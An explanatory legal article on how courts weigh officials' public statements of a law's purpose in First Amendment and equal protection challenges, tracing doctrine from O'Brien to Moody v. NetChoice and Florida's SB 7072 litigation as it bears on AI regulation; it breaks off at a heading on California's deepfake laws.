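# How officials' public statements of purpose affect court challenges to AI regulation

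## When courts ask why a measure was adopted

In the United States, a person or company harmed by a law or government order can ask a court to block it, usually on the ground that it violates the Constitution. Measures on artificial intelligence attract such lawsuits because much of the industry's business is speech, or close to it. Chatbots write text, platforms rank posts, and developers publish safety reports or resist publishing them. The officials behind these measures also talk about them. A governor may post about a bill after signing it, a sponsor may write a letter about the company that prompted it, or a president may attack a firm by name. Legislatures often put their reasons in the statute itself, as a list of findings. A measure's stated purpose is what officials say it is for, whether in its text or elsewhere.

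Challengers quote officials' public statements in court. These quotations can decide a case, but judges sometimes set them aside. In 2026, two federal courts read the same posts about the AI company Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded from its procurement, and reached opposite conclusions.

Most of the challenges rest on either the First Amendment or the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and binds states and cities as well as Congress. Equal protection forbids government from treating people differently without an adequate reason. Under either guarantee, a judge may ask why officials adopted a measure, although the Supreme Court refused to do so in its best-known statement on the subject.

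### The draft-card rule

On 31 March 1966 David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft cards on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. He later told the jury that he did it to persuade others of his antiwar beliefs. In 1965 Congress had made it a crime to knowingly destroy a draft card, and O'Brien argued that it had done so to suppress speech. He had some evidence for this, since the floor debate consisted only of remarks by one senator and two congressmen, and a Senate committee report complained about "dissident persons who disapprove of national policy."

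In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that courts do not void an otherwise constitutional law because of an alleged "illicit legislative motive." He reasoned that speeches are poor evidence of what a legislature wanted, since one member's reasons for speaking may differ from scores of others' reasons for voting (the House passed the amendment 393 to 1). Voiding the law would also achieve little, because Congress could pass the same words again after a "wiser" speech. Warren added that if he had to look for a purpose, he would also have to weigh the committee reports, which were more authoritative than the speeches. The reports expressed irritation with protesters, but they tied the ban to the smooth running of the draft.

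Warren allowed exceptions to the rule. Judges may read legislators' statements when they interpret a statute. They may also consider motive when a challenger calls the law a bill of attainder, an act by which a legislature punishes a named person or an easily identified group without trial, because they must then decide whether the law is a punishment at all. That exception may matter when a statute names one company. The test Warren applied to the draft-card law left even more room to consider purpose, because it is hard to identify the interest a government is pursuing without considering what it wanted. Under that test, a law that burdens expression only incidentally is valid if it lies within the government's power, furthers an important interest "unrelated to the suppression of free expression," and burdens expression no more than that interest requires.

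### Three tests for laws about speech

Most speech cases depend heavily on which test the judge applies. Purpose matters chiefly because it can change the test.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass. The government must prove that the law furthers a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it usually fails. Courts apply this test to content-based laws, which regulate speech because of its subject or message. They are most hostile to viewpoint discrimination, where the government disfavors speech because of the opinion it expresses.

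Intermediate scrutiny is the usual test for laws that regulate speech regardless of its content. It grew out of Warren's opinion in *O'Brien*. The government's interest must be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden much more speech than that interest requires. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive means, and it often wins.

Zauderer review is more lenient, and it covers only laws that require businesses to disclose information. Philip Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention it. Because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding factual and uncontroversial information about its own services, the requirement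 only had to be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Judges still disagree about how far the test applies beyond advertising. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, that California wanted certain clinics to post. Anyone defending a transparency law for AI companies would want this test, but the law may not qualify if a court finds the required disclosures controversial.

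### When purpose makes a neutral law content-based

The words of a facially neutral law single out no message, speaker or group. New York City had such a rule for its Central Park bandshell, requiring every performer to use the city's sound equipment and technician. Rock Against Racism, a group that held yearly concerts there, sued. In the Supreme Court's *Ward et al. v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the main question in judging neutrality is whether the government adopted the rule because it disagreed with the message. "The government's purpose is the controlling consideration," he said, which differs greatly from what Warren had written 21 years earlier. This approach helped the city, which had a file of noise complaints. After five days of testimony, the trial judge had also found that performers from grand opera to reggae were happy with the sound.

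The two opinions can be reconciled, if a little awkwardly. A bad motive does not void a law under *O'Brien*, but under *Ward* it makes the law content-based, so strict scrutiny applies and the law probably fails.

Five years later, in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court read statutory findings for the same purpose. Congress had required cable systems to carry local broadcast stations. Five justices held the requirement content-neutral because the findings persuaded them that Congress wanted to preserve free television for households without cable. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the other four, said the findings' praise of local news and educational programming showed that Congress preferred some content to other content. The majority conceded that a law favouring some speakers over others gets strict scrutiny when it reflects a preference for what those speakers say.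 Anyone drafting a law that applies only to a handful of large AI developers will have to account for that rule.

*Turner* left unclear whether a good purpose can spare a law from strict scrutiny when its text sorts speech by message. The Supreme Court's *Reed et al. v. Town of Gilbert, Arizona, et al* (2015) held that it cannot. Gilbert's sign code allowed "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet, with no time limit. A small church that met in borrowed buildings could put up only six-square-foot signs pointing to its services, no more than 12 hours beforehand, and had to remove them within an hour of the end. The appeals court thought the code neutral because the town did not disagree with the church's message. Justice Clarence Thomas replied that the appeals court had skipped the first step, which is to read the text. If the text sorts speech by message, strict scrutiny applies however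 innocent the motive, because later officials could use the same text to censor. The judge considers purpose only if the text is neutral, asking whether the government can justify the law without referring to content, or adopted it "because of disagreement with the message."

So a bad purpose can invalidate a measure even when its text is neutral, but a good purpose cannot save a measure whose text is not neutral.

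Some laws are suspect for both their text and their purpose. Vermont restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records to drug marketers, and its legislature wrote into the statute that the marketers' goals often conflicted with the state's. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court used those findings as evidence that Vermont had set out to weaken one side's message, and struck the law down. The findings were probably not decisive, because the text was already content-based, but they made the state's neutral explanations hard to believe.

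In *City of Austin, Texas v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022), the Supreme Court kept the rule that an improper purpose can make a facially neutral speech restriction content-based. Austin let businesses digitize signs on their own premises but not billboards that advertised something elsewhere. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for five justices, held that the distinction was neutral on its face because a sign's message mattered only for determining where the sign stood relative to what it advertised. But she wrote that evidence of "an impermissible purpose or justification" could still make such a rule content-based, and sent the case back because the appeals court had not considered that question. The trial judge had found no sign that the city's stated concern for beauty and safety hid a different motive. Sotomayor did not say how much evidence a challenger needs or whose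 words count. Those open questions matter when officials name their targets, as they did in Florida and Texas before the social media cases that reached the Court as *Moody v. NetChoice*.

### Kagan's explanation

Judges who disclaim any interest in motive keep coming back to it. As an explanation, Elena Kagan, then a law professor at the University of Chicago and now a Supreme Court justice, proposed in *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996) that most of free speech law is "a kind of motive-hunting" by indirect means.

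Kagan argues that officials may not restrict speech because they think an idea wrong, because it threatens their hold on office, or because they or the public dislike it. They may restrict speech because it causes harm, if they can prove enough harm. A court must then ask whether the restriction would have passed without the forbidden reason. She liked this framing because a judge can determine whether a particular factor changed the outcome without settling whether a body of several hundred people can have an intention.

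Courts have difficulty determining why a measure was adopted. Legislators will not admit to a forbidden reason and may not know they have one, and they can nearly always cite a plausible harm instead. Judges' own feelings about the speech at issue may also affect their conclusions. Counting the votes that the forbidden reason swayed won't settle the question, because a single member who controls which bills reach the floor can matter more than all the rest.

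On Kagan's account, courts therefore use substitutes for direct proof of motive, chiefly the distinction between content-based and neutral laws. She compared this to labour law, where an employee who claims she was fired for union activity makes a modest initial showing and the employer must then prove otherwise. Likewise, a content-based text raises a suspicion of bad motive, which the government can dispel by satisfying strict scrutiny.

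Her main example was *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). The city had charged a juvenile with burning a cross on a Black family's property, under an ordinance that the state's highest court had narrowed to "fighting words" about race, religion and a few other topics. Everyone on the Supreme Court agreed that the city could have banned all fighting words, but the majority held that it could not ban only these. That result is strange if the concern is how much speech a law prevents, since the narrower ban prevents less, but it makes sense if the concern is that the city was punishing ideas it disliked. The Court also counted the city's stated purpose against it, citing the city's own brief, which had described the ordinance as a way of showing that such speech "is not condoned by the majority."

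Kagan read *O'Brien* as a ruling about proof, in which motive matters but legislators' speeches are a bad way to establish it. If she is right, a frank post by the governor who signed a bill should have some value as evidence, because it is direct evidence of a motive that courts otherwise have to infer through indirect tests. It would still show only one person's reason, and the legislature might have passed the bill anyway.

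Kagan called her theory "primarily descriptive" and admitted that parts of the law don't fit it. *Reed* fits poorly, because Justice Thomas's opinion applied strict scrutiny to a town's sign code although nobody had shown that the town was hostile to any message. In January 2015, while the case was pending, The New York Times remarked that Kagan, by then a justice, was struggling with the implications of the article she had written as a professor. She voted against the town but did not join Thomas's opinion. She saw no need for strict scrutiny where there was no realistic possibility that officials were suppressing ideas, and she thought the town's code was too silly to survive any test.

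### Discriminatory purpose, animus and retaliation

These cases also involve three other claims about motive, which commentators often confuse. A town that keeps out a housing project because of the race of the likely tenants acts with a discriminatory purpose. A legislature that cuts off benefits to a group simply because it dislikes the group acts from animus. A school board that drops a teacher for criticizing it retaliates against her, whatever group she belongs to.

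The standard test for discriminatory purpose comes from *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A developer wanted to build subsidized, racially integrated housing in a nearly all-white Chicago suburb, and the village refused to rezone the land. The Supreme Court said that a challenger must show that race was a motivating factor, but not that it was the only or main one. It listed evidence a judge might consider: the effect of the decision, its historical background, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure or from the usual criteria, and the legislative or administrative history, especially what members of the deciding body said at the time. The village had followed its usual procedure and could cite a long-standing zoning policy, and it won. Two years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the Court added that foreseeing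 harm to a group is not enough. Officials must have acted at least partly because of that harm, not merely in spite of it.

The evidence of purpose was plainer in *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993). When a Santeria church, whose rites include animal sacrifice, announced plans to open in Hialeah, Florida, the city council held an emergency session and passed ordinances that banned ritual sacrifice but left almost all other killing of animals legal. The council president asked what the city could do to keep the church from opening. All nine justices voted to strike the ordinances down. The council members' remarks may not have decided the case, though people who cite it often assume they did. Kennedy analyzed the remarks using the *Arlington Heights* list, but only one colleague joined that part of his opinion, and Justice Antonin Scalia objected that lawmakers' motives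 were irrelevant. The majority relied on the pattern of exemptions in the ordinances and a formal council resolution about the practices of "certain religions."

An animus claim succeeds only when no legitimate reason can explain the law. In 1971 Congress denied food stamps to households whose members were not all related, and the legislative history mentioned "hippies" and "hippie communes." In *U.S. Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973) the government said the rule was meant to prevent fraud, but the Supreme Court found that it would do little against fraud and would mostly exclude people too poor to rearrange their households. The only remaining explanation was a bare desire to harm an unpopular group, which cannot justify a law. *Romer v. Evans* (1996) involved no such quotations. Colorado's voters had amended the state constitution to forbid any law protecting gay people from discrimination,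 and the Court inferred animus from the amendment's breadth. In both cases the Court relied mainly on the poor fit between the law and its official reason, and in *Moreno* the remarks about hippies explained the poor fit.

A retaliation claim depends on causation. Fred Doyle, an Ohio schoolteacher without tenure, told a radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The school board then declined to renew his contract, citing both the call and obscene gestures he had made at pupils. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court held that Doyle had to show that his protected speech was a motivating factor. The board could then still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the call. The justices wanted to keep employees from being worse off for speaking out, without protecting bad employees from dismissal. A similar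 defence exists against claims of discriminatory purpose. It is often the best defence left when an official's public remarks suggest an improper motive, and the proof usually has to come from files that predate those remarks.

Most successful retaliation claims concern decisions by executives. Kagan observed in a footnote that the Court routinely asks about motive when a government employer fires someone, and apparently sees that as different from asking why legislators passed a law. Some lower courts have treated this difference as a reason to bar motive-based challenges to statutes. In 2015 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia relied on *O'Brien* to reject a teachers' union's claim that Alabama had passed a payroll statute to punish the union for its politics. In January 2024 a federal judge followed that ruling in Disney's suit over a Florida law that let Governor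 Ron DeSantis appoint the board governing the land around Disney World. DeSantis had openly linked the law to Disney's criticism of a state education law. The judge dismissed the case, holding that Disney could not use lawmakers' motives to challenge a facially constitutional statute.

### The presumption of good faith

Courts must also presume that legislatures act in good faith, a protection the Supreme Court has been strengthening in disputes over electoral maps. In *Abbott v. Perez* (2018), a lower court had found that Texas drew its 2011 maps with discriminatory intent, and had required the state to prove that it no longer had that intent when it adopted new maps in 2013. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the burden of proving bad faith stays with the challenger. *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024) went further, requiring judges to start with the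 innocent reading when the evidence supports more than one.

Texas relied on the presumption again after redrawing its congressional map in 2025. According to the Constitutional Law Reporter (2025), Judge Jeffrey Brown wrote that "substantial evidence" showed a racial gerrymander, and his court ordered the state to return to its 2021 map. The evidence included the governor's statements, and the United States (2025) attacked the court's use of them in a brief supporting Texas. On 4 December 2025 the Supreme Court paused the ruling in a short order, finding that the lower court had likely erred by "construing ambiguous direct and circumstantial evidence against the legislature." It also faulted the lower court for not weighing the challengers' failure to produce an alternative map heavily against them. The Supreme Court (2026) invoked the presumption again in *Allen v. Milligan*, where it criticized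 how a district court had interpreted a state's legal disagreement.

These rulings are preliminary, and redistricting is unusual. Race and party overlap, and federal courts will not strike down a map for favoring a party, so a state can usually offer a lawful explanation. But nothing obvious limits the presumption of good faith to redistricting. "Direct" evidence includes public statements, and a state defending an AI statute can ask a judge to read a sponsor's ambiguous remark as charitably as the Court read the remarks in the Texas case.

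### What presidents and agencies say

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court gave a president's own statements little weight, even though fewer people's motives are at issue in an executive measure than in a statute. As a candidate, Donald Trump had called for "a total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States." As president, he issued a proclamation, his third attempt at a travel ban, that restricted entry from eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The text did not mention religion. Chief Justice John Roberts, for a five-justice majority, recounted the statements but asked only whether the policy had a plausible connection to national security. Several agencies had reviewed entry procedures worldwide, and the proclamation contained exceptions and a waiver scheme, so he found that animus was not the only possible explanation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's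 dissent quoted the statements at much greater length and concluded that any reasonable observer would see hostility to Muslims as the main reason for the policy.

Challengers have kept losing with this kind of evidence. In 2020 the justices rejected an equal protection challenge to ending deportation relief for people brought to the country as children. Roberts, writing for four justices on this point, described the president's remarks as "remote in time and made in unrelated contexts." The government also won *Mullin v. Doe*, a challenge to ending temporary protection for Haitians and Syrians. Brown (2026) reported in *The Supreme Court tackled race, history and the law* that a lawyer for the Haitians told the justices the true reason was the president's "racial animus towards non-white immigrants," and cited campaign remarks about immigrants "poisoning the blood of our country."

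The Court has been less forgiving of officials who decide individual cases. Three weeks before *Trump v. Hawaii*, it ruled for a Colorado baker who had refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, largely because a member of the state's civil rights commission had used a public hearing to disparage his appeal to religion. Kennedy's opinion noted that the justices disagreed about whether courts should consider lawmakers' statements, but said that remarks by a body judging one person's case were a different matter.

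*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows a different way to challenge an official reason. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal emails and testimony showed that he had wanted the question since he took office, and that his staff had gone from agency to agency looking for someone to request it. Roberts, this time with the four liberal justices, held that the stated reason appeared to be "contrived." He did not need to find a bad motive, or any particular motive, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires an agency to give its real reason. Judges can check that explanation against the agency's own files. Ross therefore had to show that his stated reason was his real one, whereas in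 *Trump v. Hawaii* it was enough that a legitimate reason, supplied by the agencies' review, could explain the policy.

The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president, so a challenger can use this argument against a cabinet secretary's order but not against a presidential proclamation. An agency that loses can also try again with an honest explanation. The Trump administration looked for one for about two weeks, then gave up, and the 2020 census went out without the citizenship question.

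## Florida and Texas social media laws: officials who named their target

In 2021, a few months after Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump over the attack on the US Capitol, Florida and Texas passed laws to stop the largest social media companies from removing or burying political posts. Officials in both states published their reasons in press releases, whereas challengers to the census question had to find Wilbur Ross's real reason in government emails. The laws' supporters said the companies were silencing conservatives. They apparently didn't expect a court to hold these statements against them, since they believed they were defending free speech.

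NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), trade associations whose members include Meta and Google, sued both states. They argued from the start that the officials' words showed what the laws were for.

### What the laws required and what officials said

Florida's law, SB 7072, applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly participants. Platforms that banned a candidate for office faced fines of $250,000 a day for a statewide race and $25,000 a day for any other. They also could not use algorithms to promote or demote posts by or about candidates, or remove or attach a note to a "journalistic enterprise's" posts because of their content. The law's definition of that term could cover a large online retailer and leave out a small newspaper.

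Florida's law also required platforms to publish their moderation standards, apply them consistently and change them no more than once every 30 days. Platforms had to give a "thorough rationale" whenever they censored a post, and tell users on request how many people had seen their posts. The law exempted any company that owned a large Florida theme park, which meant Disney and Universal, until legislators repealed the exemption in 2022 during a dispute with Disney. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the trial judge told the state's lawyer at a June 2021 hearing that he would not ask whether the lawyer had "ever dealt with a statute that's more poorly drafted."

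Texas's HB 20 was simpler than Florida's law. It barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly U.S. users from removing, demoting or restricting posts because of the viewpoint expressed, with exceptions for unlawful material and a few other categories. Platforms also had to publish their policies, report on their moderation twice a year, explain removals and hear appeals. In its findings, the legislature declared an interest in "protecting the free exchange of ideas and information" and described the platforms as common carriers, which must serve everyone, as telephone companies do.

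Officials were blunter in press releases than the legislatures were in their findings. When Governor Ron DeSantis signed Florida's SB 7072 on 24 May 2021, he promised to hold companies accountable if they enforced their rules inconsistently "to discriminate in favor of the dominant Silicon Valley ideology." His signing statement quoted the bill's House sponsor, who said that "our freedom of speech as conservatives is under attack." It also quoted the lieutenant governor, who accused "big tech oligarchs" of censoring people who disagreed with "their radical leftist narrative." The Texas law's main sponsor complained of "West Coast oligarchs," and Governor Greg Abbott wrote that silencing conservative views was "un-American" and "un-Texan" and would soon be illegal in his state.

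### Hinkle's first ruling

On 30 June 2021, the day before SB 7072 was due to take effect, Robert Hinkle, a federal trial judge in Florida, blocked most of it while the case went on. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Preliminary Injunction* (2021), he wrote that the governor's signing statement and "numerous remarks of legislators" showed "rather clearly" that the law was viewpoint-based.

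Florida legislators' remarks helped the companies even before Judge Hinkle reached the question of motive. The state had argued that platforms merely transport other people's messages and express nothing themselves. Hinkle partly agreed, noting that well over 99 percent of what appears on a social media site gets no review beyond an algorithm's, so a platform is not quite a newspaper. But legislators had complained throughout the session that the companies chose content on ideological grounds, and the legislative record was "chock full" of statements supporting the companies' claim that they exercised editorial judgment. Once officials have accused a company of slanting its content, the state's lawyers will struggle to argue that it exercises no such judgment.

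The judge in the Florida case went further on motive than most judges have. He found "substantial factual support" for the claim that legislators had acted out of hostility to the platforms' perceived liberal views, and he held that this motive, "without more," subjected the whole law to strict scrutiny. The size threshold also suggested this motive, because Florida offered no other explanation for regulating only the largest companies. When asked at the hearing to defend the theme-park exemption, the state's lawyers could not offer a theory that would save it.

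The motive finding probably didn't change the outcome for the rules on candidates and journalism. Their text sorted posts by subject or speaker, so Hinkle would have applied strict scrutiny anyway, and he added that the law would fail intermediate scrutiny too. The finding matters more for the disclosure rules, because a duty to publish moderation standards favors no viewpoint and has a good chance of surviving Zauderer review. But if the legislature's motive taints the entire law, the disclosure rules are struck down too, and Hinkle found nothing that could be "severed and survive."

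Judge Robert Pitman blocked HB 20 in December 2021 on similar reasoning. He found that Texas legislators had meant to target large platforms that they thought were biased against conservatives. His evidence included officials' remarks and a state senator's failed attempt to lower the law's threshold to 25 million users so that it would cover Parler and Gab, two sites popular with conservatives.

### The appeals court and *In re Hubbard*

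In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, agreed that most of SB 7072 was probably unconstitutional. Judge Kevin Newsom's opinion did not rely on the officials' motives, because *In re Hubbard*, the court's 2015 ruling against the Alabama teachers' union, bars motive-based challenges to facially constitutional statutes. He therefore rejected the view that the officials' remarks made the whole law unconstitutional, and assessed its provisions one by one.

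The restrictions on moderation failed even intermediate scrutiny. Florida wanted to protect users from unfair treatment, but Newsom wrote that private speakers have a First Amendment right to be "unfair," because holding a point of view means preferring some opinions to others. He also rejected the common-carrier argument, writing that a state cannot take away a company's rights "merely by labeling it a common carrier." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, quoted this reasoning with approval (EFF, 2022).

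Most of the disclosure rules survived, at least at that stage. Platforms would have to publish their standards, announce changes and reveal view counts, although Newsom thought it too burdensome to make them explain every removal. The disagreement about motive therefore affected the outcome for the provisions most like today's AI transparency laws. An AI developer resisting a reporting duty would have reason to argue, as the platforms did, that a hostile motive invalidates the entire statute. In the Eleventh Circuit, the developer would have to overcome *Hubbard*, which rejects free-speech challenges to facially constitutional statutes based on lawmakers' motives.

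Whether *Hubbard* should have decided the point is debatable. A month earlier, in the *City of Austin* billboard case, the Supreme Court had repeated that an impermissible purpose can make a facially neutral speech restriction content-based. The Alabama statute in *Hubbard* barred public employers from deducting union dues from paychecks when the union spent money on politics. The union had no constitutional right to the state's help in collecting dues, so apart from its motive, the statute restricted nobody's speech. SB 7072 directly required companies to publish certain content. Judges could avoid much of the conflict between the two lines of cases by following *Hubbard* for payroll rules and *City of Austin* for speech restrictions.

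### Why public remarks are most of the evidence

In *Hubbard*, the union subpoenaed the files of Alabama's legislative leaders, including House Speaker Mike Hubbard, and of the governor and his predecessor, looking for proof of their motive. The trial judge allowed the subpoenas, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed because of legislative privilege, which protects lawmakers from having to testify or hand over documents about their legislative work.

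The Constitution explicitly protects members of Congress in this way. Federal judges have developed a similar privilege for state legislators, reasoning that lawmakers will deliberate less freely and have less time for their work if every opponent of a bill can demand their correspondence. In *Hubbard* the court extended the privilege to governors when they help to propose or pass legislation. It also held that the privilege applied with full force because the union wanted the files only to learn why the lawmakers had acted. The privilege can give way in federal criminal prosecutions, and judges disagree about how often it should give way in civil cases, but the trend in the South has favored legislators. In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit blocked subpoenas from professors who wanted to prove a discriminatory purpose behind Florida's law on how universities teach about race. The same year the Fifth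 Circuit, which covers Texas, protected legislators' communications with a local party official about an election bill.

People who challenge a state statute in court draw their evidence of motive largely from officials' public statements, which they can get without a subpoena, along with the bill's drafting history and recordings of debates. Public statements overrepresent what politicians think their voters want to hear. Relying on them also penalizes candor, because legislators who express hostility only in private messages leave challengers much less to quote.

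Executive agencies get less protection, which is how the emails in the census case came out.

### The Supreme Court and the mix of speech

The Fifth Circuit upheld HB 20 in September 2022. Judge Andrew Oldham considered the platforms' moderation censorship, not speech. He added that even if it was speech, the law would pass intermediate scrutiny because Texas had an important interest in protecting the free exchange of ideas. The wording of that interest came almost verbatim from the legislature's findings.

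After two appeals courts reached conflicting rulings, the Supreme Court took both cases and decided them together on 1 July 2024 as *Moody v. NetChoice*. All nine justices agreed to vacate both rulings but, as WUSF (2025) reported, the Court did not settle whether the laws were constitutional, and Florida's restrictions stayed blocked. The trade associations had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law in general, not only as it affects one company. To win a facial challenge under the First Amendment, a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. Neither appeals court had made that comparison.

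Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained why the Fifth Circuit was wrong about the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. Four colleagues joined that part of her opinion. She wrote that a platform that compiles other people's posts under its own standards is engaged in expression, and that Texas could not override its choices. She did not decide between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because even intermediate scrutiny requires an interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and Texas wanted to change the mix of speech on the platforms.

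She established that aim mainly from Texas's own briefs, in which the state's lawyers said the law responded to platforms "favoring certain viewpoints." She then noted that the law's sponsor and the governor had said the same thing with "a bit more color," and quoted them. Their remarks corroborated a purpose that Texas had already admitted in court. She concluded that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance." *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, CCIA's summary of the case, quotes that sentence.

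The Court applied the rule to newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), striking down a Florida law that made them print replies from candidates they had attacked. Two years later it said that government may not restrict some speakers to increase the relative voice of others. Texas relied on *Turner*, a cable television case in which the Court had accepted Congress's interest in preserving many sources of information. Kagan replied that Congress had been trying to keep local broadcasters in business, not to correct what cable operators chose to show.

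In her 1996 article, Kagan assumed that officials hide forbidden reasons, leaving judges to detect them indirectly. Texas officials considered ideological balance a good reason for their law and did not hide it, and the state's lawyers defended the law on that ground. Kagan could therefore judge the interest the state put forward, as even *O'Brien* requires, without finding out what legislators privately wanted. A state would find it hard to evade the ruling by citing its legislators' good faith, since an honest legislature can pursue an invalid goal.

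It is unclear how much weight the passage carries. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, called it nonbinding. It also addressed only two companies' feeds on a preliminary record, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to the trial court to develop the facts. If the rule holds, courts would probably also strike down a law requiring AI developers to make their chatbots politically balanced, provided that a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, raised a similar doubt about platforms, asking whether a company that hands its moderation to an AI tool is still expressing its own views.

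### Florida's new explanation

The Florida case went back to Hinkle, and in 2026 both sides asked him for summary judgment, a final decision without a trial. The State of Florida's *Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the law's purpose as combating "inconsistent and unfair treatment of users by social-media companies." DeSantis had also mentioned inconsistency in 2021, but in the same sentence as the Silicon Valley ideology, which the lawyers left out of their statement of purpose.

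Florida's main argument would have made the law's purpose irrelevant. The state said platforms aim above all to keep users engaged and leave the choice of posts to automated systems. Its expert, Ravi Bapna, wrote that these algorithms work "less like editors and more like mirrors," reflecting users' past behavior back at them. If no one is speaking, the First Amendment does not apply, and a judge has no reason to ask whether legislators disliked the message. The trade associations answered that Florida had passed the law "to punish select websites" for editorial choices it disfavored. NetChoice and CCIA's *Plaintiffs' Response in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites the governor's press release from five years earlier.

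On 18 June 2026, Hinkle called the state's position "plainly incorrect" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). He reasoned that the First Amendment covers feeds that mix human judgment with automation, because people write the platforms' standards, build the algorithms that apply them and keep a great deal of material off the sites. He also pointed out that Florida contradicted itself, since its law requires platforms to apply their standards consistently, yet a decision made by a preset algorithm alone would be hard to call inconsistent.

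He did allow that a platform that mostly shows people whatever keeps them watching might have to accept regulation that would fail elsewhere. He cited as an example a November 2025 appeals ruling on a different Florida law, which restricts children's use of social media. On 14 October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit let the state enforce that law, including its ban on accounts for children under 14. The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reported that the judges thought the law was likely content-neutral. Florida has thus had much more success in court with this law than with its law about political bias.

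### Why the finding did not end the case

Hinkle opened the June order by repeating his finding from 2021. He wrote that the signing statement and the legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that the law was viewpoint-based and "designed to curb the platforms' purported liberal bias." He then denied both sides' motions and did not mention the remarks again in the 16-page order.

The challengers' obstacle was that they had challenged the law on its face. A bad purpose, if it counts at all, counts against a law as a whole, but *Moody* requires a judge to go through the law's applications and weigh them. SB 7072 has many applications because it defines a social media platform to include any sufficiently large service that lets multiple users access a server. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida (2025) had already held that the law reaches beyond social media as most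 people understand it. The careless drafting that Hinkle had criticized in 2021 now helped the state, because some of the covered services may make no expressive choices. Where a rule burdens no speech, proof that legislators disliked liberal speech does not help the challenger. Hinkle concluded that the law was unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications, but the evidence did not settle beyond dispute whether there were enough of them for the facial challenge to succeed.

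The trade associations had tried to avoid this problem by adding a narrower claim, covering only their members' websites when they curate users' posts. Hinkle thought it was still too broad, because an as-applied claim concerns a particular party and the associations sought a ruling about a whole class of companies. Under Eleventh Circuit precedent, such a "quasi-facial" claim has to meet the facial standard wherever it goes beyond the challenger's own circumstances.

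The plaintiffs came closest to winning on vagueness, a claim that doesn't depend on the officials' motive. SB 7072 bars platforms from using algorithms that place a candidate's post ahead of, below, or more or less prominently than other posts. Hinkle wrote that because every post in a feed has to go somewhere, obeying the rule is "literally impossible" unless the platform shuts down. He said he might well have ruled for a single company that had brought only this claim, but he left it for trial because the same witnesses would be testifying about the other claims anyway.

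Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) blamed the Supreme Court for the delay. NetChoice welcomed the reasoning, and its litigation director said in *Another Blow to Florida's SB 7072* that the law "was designed from the start to punish websites for their political viewpoints."

*Hubbard* may also explain why Hinkle made so little use of his own finding, though he did not discuss the case in the order. The Supreme Court vacated the Eleventh Circuit's 2022 opinion in the Florida case, but *Hubbard*, decided in 2015, still binds him.

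### The September trial

In December 2025, Hinkle reserved 8 September 2026 for a trial in case one was needed (Ocala Gazette, *State News Briefs*, 2025). At a hearing in June, he said a trial would probably be needed unless he changed his mind about whether the trade associations could sue on their members' behalf (Dinzeo, *Tech challenge to Florida social media law likely headed to trial*, 2026). After he denied summary judgment, *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) described the September proceeding as a bench trial, which a judge decides without a jury.

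NetChoice's timeline of the case ends with the June ruling, and no press report since then appears to describe a trial, a postponement or a verdict. As of that ruling, the parties were still observing the injunction as narrowed by the Eleventh Circuit in 2022, so Florida has gone more than five years without enforcing the law's main restrictions.

In a bench trial, Hinkle would decide the facts himself. He has twice written that he has little doubt about what the governor and legislators wanted. The facts still in dispute are which services the law covers and how those services choose what to show.

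## California's election deepfake laws: the governor's post about a parody video

Unlike Florida's officials, who attacked the politics of a whole industry, California Governor Gavin Newsom complained about one video and promised a law against it. Courts have since struck down both election deepfake laws he signed. The plaintiffs presented his statement to the judge on the first day of the case, but the judge never relied on it.

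### From the video to the lawsuit

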